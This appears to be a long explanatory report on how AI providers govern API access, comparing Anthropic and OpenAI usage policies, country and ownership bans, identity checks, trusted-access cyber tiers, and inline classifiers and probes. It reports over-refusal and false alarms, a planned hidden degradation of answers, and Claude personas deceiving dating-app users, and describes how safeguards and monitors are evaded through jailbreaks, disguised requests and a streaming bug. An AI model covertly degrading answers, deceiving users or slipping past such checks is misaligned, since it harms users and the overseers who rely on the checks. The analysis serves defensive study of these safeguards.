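HKU SPACE's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* republishes an account by the AWS architect Zaid Barkat of a customer, a global organisation based in the United States, that wanted its engineers to use Claude Code. The customer's compliance team insisted that all inference run in London, so calling the model from London was not enough.

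AWS first tried Mantle, a newer Bedrock endpoint that can confine Claude to a single region. Mantle could do this in seven regions, including Ireland, Stockholm and Tokyo, but in London it offered only an EU endpoint and a global one. The EU endpoint could send a request from London to Frankfurt, Ireland or Paris, which the customer wanted to prevent.

The older Bedrock endpoint offered inference in London alone, but only for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Customers who could accept inference in Ireland could have used Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic says on its regional page that regional customers get the same frontier models as everyone else. This was not true for London, though it may be true for a whole geography.

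Bedrock required calls to these models to go through an inference profile, and the ready-made profiles all allowed several regions. The team therefore created its own profiles, which pointed only to the copies of the models in London, and added a permission rule that rejected calls to any other region. Barkat estimates the extra work at about five minutes per model family, so the main drawback of the London requirement was having to use older models.

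AWS's activity logs record a request in its source region even when AWS processes it on another continent, so an entry in London's log shows where the call arrived, not where the model ran. To prove compliance, Barkat recommends checking that every call appears in London's log and none in any other region's, and that any refused call traces back to a deliberate test, but these checks prove less than he claims. The profile name, which the log also records, is better evidence because that profile leads only to the model in London. Even then, the customer has to trust AWS to route the request as the profile specifies.

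## Who may use the API, and what must they agree to?

OpenAI gradually stopped reviewing every application before launch. According to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2026), it let developers launch without waiting for approval starting in October 2022, and in November it stopped requiring them to register their applications. OpenAI has since begun checking customers again, but it now looks more at who they are than at what they are building.

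Every developer must accept a contract and a usage policy, and be in a country the provider serves. OpenAI may ask for identity documents before it unlocks certain models or features, and it reserves its strongest hacking tools for organisations it has vetted separately.

### What the policies forbid

Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026 and OpenAI's on 20 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. Anthropic's policy binds everyone who submits text to Claude, including the end users of a developer's product.

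The two lists overlap heavily. Both companies forbid weapons development, fraud, the sexual exploitation of children, the promotion of suicide, and attempts to get round their safeguards. Both also forbid breaking into other people's computer systems, though Anthropic allows security testing that the system's owner has authorised. The lists differ more on politics, sex and policing.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
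|---|---|---|
| Political campaigning | Allowed unless deceptive or otherwise prohibited | Forbidden |
| Sexually explicit content involving adults | Forbidden | No general ban; forbids sexual violence and non-consensual content |
| Decisions in law enforcement | Forbidden, though government contracts may differ | Only with OpenAI's review and approval |
| Real-money gambling | No specific ban | Forbidden |
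| Training another model on the answers | Forbidden without permission | Forbidden if the new model is meant to replace OpenAI's |

Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that Anthropic dropped a blanket ban on personalised campaign targeting this year, so a campaign may now use Claude to prepare voter information in several languages. OpenAI still forbids campaigning, which its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

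OpenAI's distillation ban prohibits developers from training a rival model on its models' answers. It also prohibits using its models to score, rank or filter a rival model's training data, even if somebody else does the training. OpenAI justifies the ban by saying that distilled models lose safeguards, but that risk doesn't explain why the ban covers only substitutes for OpenAI's own products. A more obvious reason for that limit is to protect its business. Anthropic's ban refers to any AI model, so read literally, it requires a developer to get permission even to train a small spam filter on Claude's answers.

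### Uses that need a human reviewer

Some uses are legal and valuable but can seriously hurt someone if the model is wrong. Anthropic lists eleven such areas, including medical treatment, credit, hiring, housing and public benefits. In these areas, a qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. The duty to disclose AI's involvement also applies in all eleven.

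Suppose the travel company also sells insurance and uses Claude to assess claims. If Claude recommends paying a claim in full, the company can pay without human review, where the law permits. If Claude recommends paying half or nothing, a qualified person must review the case first. Reviewers can then focus on the decisions that could harm a customer. A general explanation of how travel insurance works needs no review, because it isn't about a particular customer's circumstances.

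OpenAI's shorter rule bars developers from automating high-stakes actions in a similar list of areas without human review, and from offering tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Neither company can easily check whether customers comply. For example, a provider can see the claim a customer submits and the recommendation the model returns, but not whether anyone read the recommendation before the customer sent its letter.

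Anthropic has also added rules for machinery that acts on Claude's output without a person approving each action. If the machinery could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time. The machinery must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic, as it could during an API outage. The equipment itself or a separate controller must enforce limits on speed, force or temperature, so that a bad answer from the model can't override them.

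### What developers owe their end users

A chatbot built on Claude must tell people that they are talking to AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also require the developer to warn users that factual statements in the answers may be wrong and need independent checking. Products for children have further rules. OpenAI forbids developers to suggest that the AI itself holds professional credentials.

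Anthropic holds developers responsible for all activity under their accounts, and for whatever their agents do through browsers and other tools. If a traveller used the chatbot to write phishing emails and a victim sued Anthropic, the travel company would have to defend Anthropic and cover any judgment. The contract generally limits damages to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, but that cap doesn't apply here. A small developer could therefore owe far more than it ever spent on the API, so it has a strong reason to monitor what its users do.

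### Supported countries and the ownership rule

Anthropic publishes a list of supported countries. Any country not on the list is unsupported, according to the policy text quoted in 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026). The Russian news site names China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen among the countries left out. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China.

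Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* reports that Anthropic's rule applies whether developers get Claude through the API, a cloud platform or a reseller. Developers also may not give end users access that breaks the rule, and 72news.ru reports that being physically present in an unsupported country makes someone ineligible. Read literally, the rule requires the travel company to switch off its chatbot for a customer who opens it on a trip to Shanghai.

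Companies could easily get round a rule based only on location. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) said that companies from restricted regions were still using its services, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. Anthropic therefore barred organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

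Anthropic gave two main reasons for the ban. Governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a foreign subsidiary might be unable to refuse. Such companies might also use Claude to build tools for military and intelligence services, or distil it to improve their own models. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, called the ban the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company.

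A firm can be ineligible even if it passes the 50% test, because the rule also covers control. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which in turn owns 60% of a software firm in Dublin. The Shanghai company's share of the Dublin firm is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, but it can outvote the other owners at both levels, so the Dublin firm is almost certainly ineligible.

Anthropic restated the rule in the policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) explains that the rule excludes any organisation that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that is majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations there. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the 50% test in the 2025 announcement mentioned only companies as owners. Under that test, several private investors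 in Moscow who together owned a firm might reasonably have thought it was eligible, whereas the new policy excludes it.

Press reports disagree about which individual owners count. 72news.ru describes them as citizens of unsupported countries, while EconoTimes describes them as people in those regions. A Chinese founder who lives in Berlin would count under the first reading but not the second.

Identity checks make this ambiguity worse. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users said they lost their accounts after verifying themselves with Chinese passports, while others said they could still use Claude. These are self-reports, and the closures may have had other causes. A passport proves nationality but doesn't reliably show where its holder lives, so it is a poor way to enforce a rule about location.

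### Proving who holds the account

OpenAI introduced organisation verification for its API in April 2025. Under the current process, described in *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for business verification, identity verification or both before a customer can use certain products, features or models.

OpenAI asks a business for its legal name, address and accurate information about its activities or intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI may also request a tax or registration number, official documents and proof that the applicant is authorised to act for the business. The review can include searching official registers and screening for compliance risks.

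To verify their identity with OpenAI, a person needs an original, physical, government-issued ID, such as a passport, driving licence or residence permit, and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI does not accept scans or digital IDs. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block access if someone tries to verify several.

OpenAI won't give details of individual verification decisions, and its staff can't override them, though some applicants can retry or appeal. A customer who fails keeps their existing access. Verification is therefore required only for particular products, and many developers may never need it.

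Anthropic's contract also requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service.

### Trusted access through Daybreak

Cybersecurity shows why providers might want to treat customers differently. A request to prove that a software flaw is exploitable looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker. Accepting such requests from everyone helps attackers, but refusing them obstructs defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates.

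A trusted access programme gives vetted customers capabilities that others don't get. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In August, it added two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and mainly reduces refusals on general-purpose models. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems and for controlled research on vulnerabilities. It adds models that OpenAI trained for cybersecurity, and it requires separate approval.

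| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
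| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a further approval |

Approval is narrow. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that Blue approval covers only the authorised person or service, the workspace or API organisation and project, the model, and the product used to access it. Suppose a security firm has Red approval and wants to use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November 2026.

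1. The firm gets a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber.
2. An owner of its API organisation switches on Daybreak Red for one internal project.
3. The firm gives OpenAI an allowlist, the network addresses from which that project may send requests.
4. Each request names both the model and the Daybreak tier.

The allowlist protects against stolen keys, because a thief who copied the project's API key would also have to send requests through the firm's own network. Keeping Daybreak to one project also keeps it away from the firm's customers. OpenAI forbids approved organisations to resell it or build it into anything that outsiders use. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

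Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be at least 18, hold a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key, a small device that a thief can't copy over the internet. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to meet the security requirements.

Even vetted customers get a restricted model. When OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 under the programme, OpenAI still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems, according to its *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*.

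OpenAI requires the extra step for GPT-6 Cyber because it rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous capabilities. It rates GPT-5.6 Cyber "High". OpenAI officials said that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Those findings let Firefox's developers fix the flaws, but an attacker with the same model could have kept them secret.

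Anthropic similarly distinguishes adjusting safeguards from restricting a model. Customers can apply to its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program for adjusted safeguards in those fields. Claude Mythos Preview is available to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Anthropic has announced that it is extending the project to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. Daybreak is probably easier for an outsider to enter, at least at the Blue tier, because an individual can apply.

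### How much do identity checks achieve?

The best argument for identity checks is that they make a ban harder to escape. Without them, a banned user can open another account with a new email address and payment card. If a product requires verification and each person can verify only one account, the banned user has to find somebody else's ID. People may also behave better when the provider knows their name. Some knowledge of who is asking also lets OpenAI give a security firm and a burglar different answers.

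But an identity check doesn't establish who writes the prompts. Asking for an original ID and a selfie makes forgery harder, but does little if the owner sells or lends their identity. A shell company can have genuine registration papers. The foreign subsidiaries that Anthropic complained about in 2025 would have passed a check of where they were incorporated. Once an organisation passes, anyone with its API key can usually send requests in its name.

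There is little evidence of how well these checks work. OpenAI's verification guide has no figures for forged documents caught, honest applicants rejected or misuse prevented. Its statement that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, relayed by The Vanguard USA, indicates only how many people were admitted. 72news.ru reports that in September Anthropic blocked users who had allegedly produced content for Russian media. If that is right, monitoring caught people whom the entry rules may have missed, but the report doesn't show how many others remained.

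The drawbacks of verification are easier to identify. A developer whose country issues only digital IDs, or whose passport has expired, can fail without having done anything wrong, and may never learn why. A small firm has to spend time on paperwork that a large company can hand to its lawyers. Verification also gives the provider a person's legal name, and possibly their photograph, alongside an account that may contain sensitive prompts. A leak that connected the two could endanger a journalist or a dissident.

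Both policies also hinder independent researchers by restricting tests of safeguards. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids jailbreaking (getting a model to bypass its restrictions) without prior authorisation. Outsiders therefore need a company's consent to test whether its safeguards work. This adds to Bucknall and Trager's concern that gated access makes models harder to evaluate.

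Some security researchers also say that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. The complaint is most convincing for people who work alone. They can't apply for Red, and Blue doesn't reduce refusals for them on GPT-6 Astra or any of the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models that Daybreak covers. A freelance defender who passes every check must therefore do the most sensitive work on older or weaker models.

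## How do safety checks work while an answer is being written?

A provider may verify a customer once and then answer their requests for years, so it also has to check the requests and answers. The best-studied inline checks cover hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while other methods enforce much of the usage policy.

### Checks from the prompt to the last token

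The earliest check is part of the model itself. During training, the provider rewards the model for declining harmful requests, so it writes a refusal as it would any other answer. This check uses the whole conversation and adds no delay, but training alone works poorly against jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used jailbreaks to try to get information about chemical weapons from a Claude model. The model refused 14% of the attempts on its own and over 95% with classifiers checking its input and output.

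An input classifier scores the prompt. If the service waits for the score before it starts the main model, the check adds its full running time to the time to first token. Running the two at the same time avoids most of that delay. In the earlier latency example, the main model took 0.2 seconds to read the prompt, so a classifier that finished in 0.1 seconds would add no delay. The classifier's main limitation is that it scores only the prompt, and a question about a toxin might lead to either first-aid advice or a production method.

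An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to estimate, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The service stops the stream when the score passes a threshold. The delay this adds depends mostly on how much text the service holds back while it waits for a score.

Some answers look harmless alone but are clearly dangerous when read with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then checks the answer together with it, a batch of tokens at a time.

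A probe doesn't read text at all. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe can run on the prompt, the answer or both. It adds almost no delay because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an openly published Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Only the company running the model can use a probe, because it needs access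 to the activations.

Probes take little compute to run, but training them to check an answer as it is written is hard. For example, two conversations might begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson before one of them turns to weapons. If the training data labels every token with the verdict on its whole conversation, the probe learns to give the shared lesson a 50% chance of harm. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so the opening lesson counted for little. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak tests, the resulting probe let through roughly 1.4% of attacks, nearly as few as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

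### How much of the answer to hold back

Streaming makes it harder to stop an answer in time, because a classifier may not recognise a harmful passage until the model has written part of it. If the service sends every token immediately, that part reaches the customer before the service can stop the answer. The service can instead hold back the latest 40 tokens, or about 30 words. If the model writes 80 tokens a second, this delays the start of the text by half a second but doesn't slow it after that.

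That delay is about as long as the one from using the far region in the earlier example, and holding back 40 tokens doesn't guarantee safety. If the classifier needs 60 tokens to recognise the problem, the service has already sent 20 of them. Faster hardware shortens the delay to about 0.05 seconds at 750 tokens a second, but the classifier then has to keep up with a much faster model. A developer who doesn't need streaming avoids the trade-off, because the service can check the whole answer before sending it.

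Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns developers that a refusal can arrive after part of the answer has been sent and tells them to discard that part. The travel company's chatbot could delete the text from a customer's screen, but someone who wanted the forbidden information would keep a copy.

Bugs in the surrounding software can also let flagged text through. During the 2025 tests, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had flagged the answers correctly, but a fault in the service let through up to 128 more tokens after each flag, or up to 1.6 seconds of text at 80 tokens a second.

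### Why two-stage screening is so much cheaper

Suppose a full classifier uses 25% as much computing power as the main model. Running it on all traffic adds 25% to the provider's computing bill. Now suppose a probe costing 0.1% screens everything and sends the most suspicious 2% of traffic to the same classifier:

0.1% + (2% × 25%) = 0.6%

The second arrangement uses about one-fortieth as much compute. The probe can also flag too much without causing refusals, because a flag only triggers a closer check. Even if it flagged 10% of traffic, the total would be only 2.6%. The risk is that harmful content the probe misses never reaches the better classifier.

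This only works if the first stage uses very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues first tried a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the full classifier. It sent only about 10% of traffic to the second stage, but it accounted for about 77% of the system's total compute because it processed all the traffic. Replacing it with a probe cut the system's compute use by a factor of about eight.

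Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has also used two stages, the first of which is a fast filter that checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology. Anthropic's first stage checks for jailbreak attempts instead.

### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The "constitution" in the name is a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It might permit explaining school chemistry and forbid explaining how to purify a restricted chemical. Sharma and colleagues had a language model generate thousands of example conversations from such a list, then varied them through translation, rephrasing and known jailbreak techniques. They trained the classifiers on the results. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can rewrite the list and generate new training data.

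Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to extract answers to ten forbidden questions, offering up to $15,000. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. They then built a more practical version, which raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The result against human attackers and the small increase in refusals therefore come from different systems. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak, a method that works across most questions in a dangerous field.

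The 2026 study compared four designs. Testers had to get answers to eight forbidden questions, and a vulnerability counted as high-risk if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

| Design | Compute, relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
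| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the final design, the probe sent about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic to the second stage in December 2025. For those exchanges, the system combined the probe's score with the classifier's, giving the probe 55% of the weight. This helped because the two tended to make different mistakes. Anthropic estimates that protecting Claude Opus 4 with this system would take roughly 1% more computing.

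The saving in compute is large and convincing. The improvement in refusals is less impressive than Anthropic makes it sound. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. But the older design's rate in the new study was only 0.073%, so the drop from there is about a third, and both intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one.

The evidence on robustness is also weaker than the table suggests. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final design. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four on average, but they would still have found one or none about one time in nine if the attempts were independent. The designs also protected different models, and the test questions and rewards changed along the way. Still, the one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated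 1,736 hours of testing. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Getting past the checks can also make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one technique that disguised the request and the answer, and to 49% with another. An attacker may therefore get a wrong answer, which a novice may not notice.

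### Google's probes for Gemini

Hacking is also hard to screen for automatically because attackers' and defenders' requests overlap. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They examined only prompts, so their results don't show how well the probes would work on a streaming answer.

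Long prompts were the main difficulty for Kramár and colleagues. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a simple probe averages its score over all of them, so one harmful sentence in a long prompt of ordinary code barely changes the average. Training on very long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much. They got a similar result by training on short prompts and having the probe score every run of ten tokens and keep the highest score.

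They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they also prompted to act as a classifier:

| Error | Simple averaging probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
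| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Overall weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The overall figure weights a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms could affect almost anyone. A company more worried about attacks would rank the classifiers differently.

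The selected probe performed nearly as well as Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google also combined the two, so that the probe classifies the clearly harmless and clearly harmful prompts and Flash handles the uncertain ones. With Flash handling 8% of the prompts, the combination had a lower measured error than either part alone, but the margins of uncertainty are wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, can only send an exchange for a second check.

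Google has since put such probes into Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. All of these checks remain vulnerable to people skilled and patient enough to disguise their requests.

### What the developer receives after a flag

IT Brief reports that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four groups (prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign) and uses them to decide whether to allow, monitor or block each request.

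When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request, the API returns a response marked as a refusal. The response has the status code that normally means success, so a developer who only monitors errors will miss it. It usually names a category, such as cybersecurity, biology or help with building a competing AI model. When a customer has a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, OpenAI can return an error for suspicious cybersecurity requests, even after the answer has started streaming.

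Anthropic also blocks requests that ask a model to reproduce its private reasoning in the answer. The classifier may block an innocent request, for example if the travel company's template for refund decisions includes a field called "reasoning". Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

Switching to a weaker model is often more useful than refusing. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If its classifiers linked a request to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, Anthropic sent the request to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. The weaker model could still help a student with homework but was less useful to someone planning an attack. Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

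API developers have to turn on switching to a replacement model themselves, or a blocked request returns a refusal. They can accept the replacement that Anthropic recommends or choose up to three models themselves. If the block comes before any output, the customer waits for both the failed attempt and the start of the new one. If it comes partway through a stream, the replacement continues from the text already written. The conversation then stays with the replacement for about an hour, so one false alarm can leave a customer with the weaker model for many turns. If the replacement model is overloaded or the developer has reached its rate limit, the switch fails and the developer gets the original refusal.

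Anthropic charges developers for any refusal that comes partway through an answer. It also charges for refusals before any output if the category is biology, competing AI models or extraction of reasoning. It says this discourages large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and that false alarms are rare in these categories. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a biologist whose 200,000-token prompt triggered a false alarm would pay $2 and receive no answer.

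### False alarms and hidden limits

Anthropic said at launch that the switch to Opus 4.8 affected fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, and admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. The rate varied widely between users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw the switch on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. A biologist would have seen it far more often, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology.

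Some false alarms were absurd. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking "What is protein?" and getting the weaker model, though the question worked normally soon afterwards. ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz said standard cancer terminology had set off the safeguards.

A safeguard that users couldn't see caused more anger. Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of the document describing Fable 5's safety tests that it would, without telling users, subtly worsen answers to requests about developing frontier language models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling", and other critics said it would obstruct academic research and make the model impossible to test fairly. Fortune (2026) reported that the backlash began within hours of the release.

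Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. It began sending such requests openly to Opus 4.8 and promised API users a reason for each refusal. Its explanation for the original policy, reproduced by Willison (2026), was that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The critics had the better case, though the security argument has some merit. Developers who get a deliberately bad answer may build it into a product or blame their own code, whereas after a refusal they can rephrase the question or change models.

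False alarms in programming increased before they declined. When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, Anthropic acknowledged that its new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes complaints on Reddit and elsewhere that the filters were blocking many software tasks. Because people with complaints are more likely to post, these reports don't show how common the problem was, but they match what Anthropic said. OpenAI also accepts that its checks may occasionally flag legitimate security work.

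*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains Anthropic's August update to its biology classifier. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, this cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday health questions, study and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

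Anthropic also keeps a safety margin, blocking some requests it considers very likely harmless. It reasons that a sophisticated attacker can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and that a single mistake in biology could be catastrophic. That justifies some false alarms, but it doesn't establish how many are acceptable. Anthropic says the retrained classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no figure for how many it misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the 85% reduction also reduced safety, or by how much.

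## How is abuse found afterwards, and what happens to the account?

Inline checks look at one conversation at a time, so they miss misuse that doesn't show in any single conversation. In April 2026, a studio based in China was running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played about three-quarters of the people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports over 4,700 of these invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio advertised its service as fully human, but its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play product, and nothing inside a conversation revealed the deception.

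In another case, someone buying equipment for Russian government and defence customers asked Claude about price quotes, tenders and suppliers. Any trading company might send the same requests.

To find such cases, a provider needs retrospective monitoring, which can't take back an answer but can prevent the next thousand.

### From the log to a decision

The search for past abuse starts with the abuse-monitoring log. OpenAI's logs may contain classifier results as well as prompts and answers, so a score too low to block a request can still count later as part of a pattern. OpenAI creates these logs for almost every API feature, but not for audio transcription or its free moderation tool. It usually keeps them for up to 30 days, so records from the first weeks of a three-month campaign may be gone before anyone notices the campaign, unless OpenAI has had a reason to keep them longer. Some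 customers have arrangements that keep their content out of the logs.

Software then scores the stored traffic. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so the provider can use a slower, more careful classifier than it could inline, and can read the start of a conversation knowing how it ended.

Next, the provider groups the results by account, by end user and by set of accounts that seem related. Anthropic has linked accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing, network addresses and request metadata.

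People usually have to decide the difficult cases. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. Reviewers can't use a score to tell these apart, because the difference depends on who is doing the work and why. Depending on what the reviewers conclude, the provider may do nothing, send a warning, restrict one user, close the account or alert the authorities.

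### Why a single flag proves little

Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a check catches 90% of the harmful requests but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The check produces 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. These numbers are illustrative, but the problem is general. At two minutes per flag, reviewing one day's flags would take about 420 people a full eight-hour shift, almost all of it spent reading innocent people's messages.

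Counting flags per account works much better. If an innocent account sends 100 requests, the probability of exactly five false flags is

C(100, 5) × 0.001⁵ × 0.999⁹⁵ ≈ 6.8 in 100 million

Here C(100, 5) is the number of ways to pick five requests out of 100. Including the chance of six or more flags raises the total to about 7 in 100 million. With a million such accounts a day, a threshold of five flags would catch an innocent one about once every two weeks. An account that sent 20 harmful requests would almost certainly cross the threshold, because the check would flag 18 of them on average. The threshold misses anyone who sends only a few harmful requests from each account, so providers also look for links between accounts.

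This calculation assumes that each error is independent of the others, which isn't true for legitimate security researchers. A researcher may spend all day asking about the same piece of malicious software, and whatever caused the check's first error will probably cause more.

Security researchers are also more likely to have a legitimate request wrongly flagged. Google's selected probe wrongly flagged 6.71% of legitimate security questions, nearly ten times its rate for ordinary coding requests. A researcher who asked 100 such questions would collect at least five false flags about 80% of the time, even if the errors were independent. Five flags are therefore very weak evidence of abuse by someone who tests networks for a living, though they would be strong evidence against someone who normally asks about flights. Trusted access programmes help the provider tell these customers apart.

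### One traveller or the whole company

The threshold also fails when one account serves many people. If the travel company's 10,000 customers each send 100 requests a day, the check will raise about 1,000 false flags a day on the company's account. A threshold of five flags would suspend the account within about ten minutes. A threshold of 2,000 would avoid that suspension, but 18 correct flags from one abusive customer would then go unnoticed among the false ones.

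A safety identifier is a code that the developer attaches to every request from the same person, so that the provider can count flags for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing the person's username or email address, which turns it into a scrambled string that OpenAI can't read directly. However, anyone who already has a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for a match. A hashed internal customer number, which OpenAI also suggests, reveals less.

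For visitors who haven't logged in, the developer can send a session code that links the requests from one visit, but the same person may get a new code the next day. The identifiers also don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so a company that uses one for text and another for voice has to send the same code to both.

OpenAI recommends identifiers for products that people use directly, but does not require them. Developers still have a strong reason to use them, because they largely determine who is affected when OpenAI responds to abuse.

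### OpenAI's warnings and suspensions

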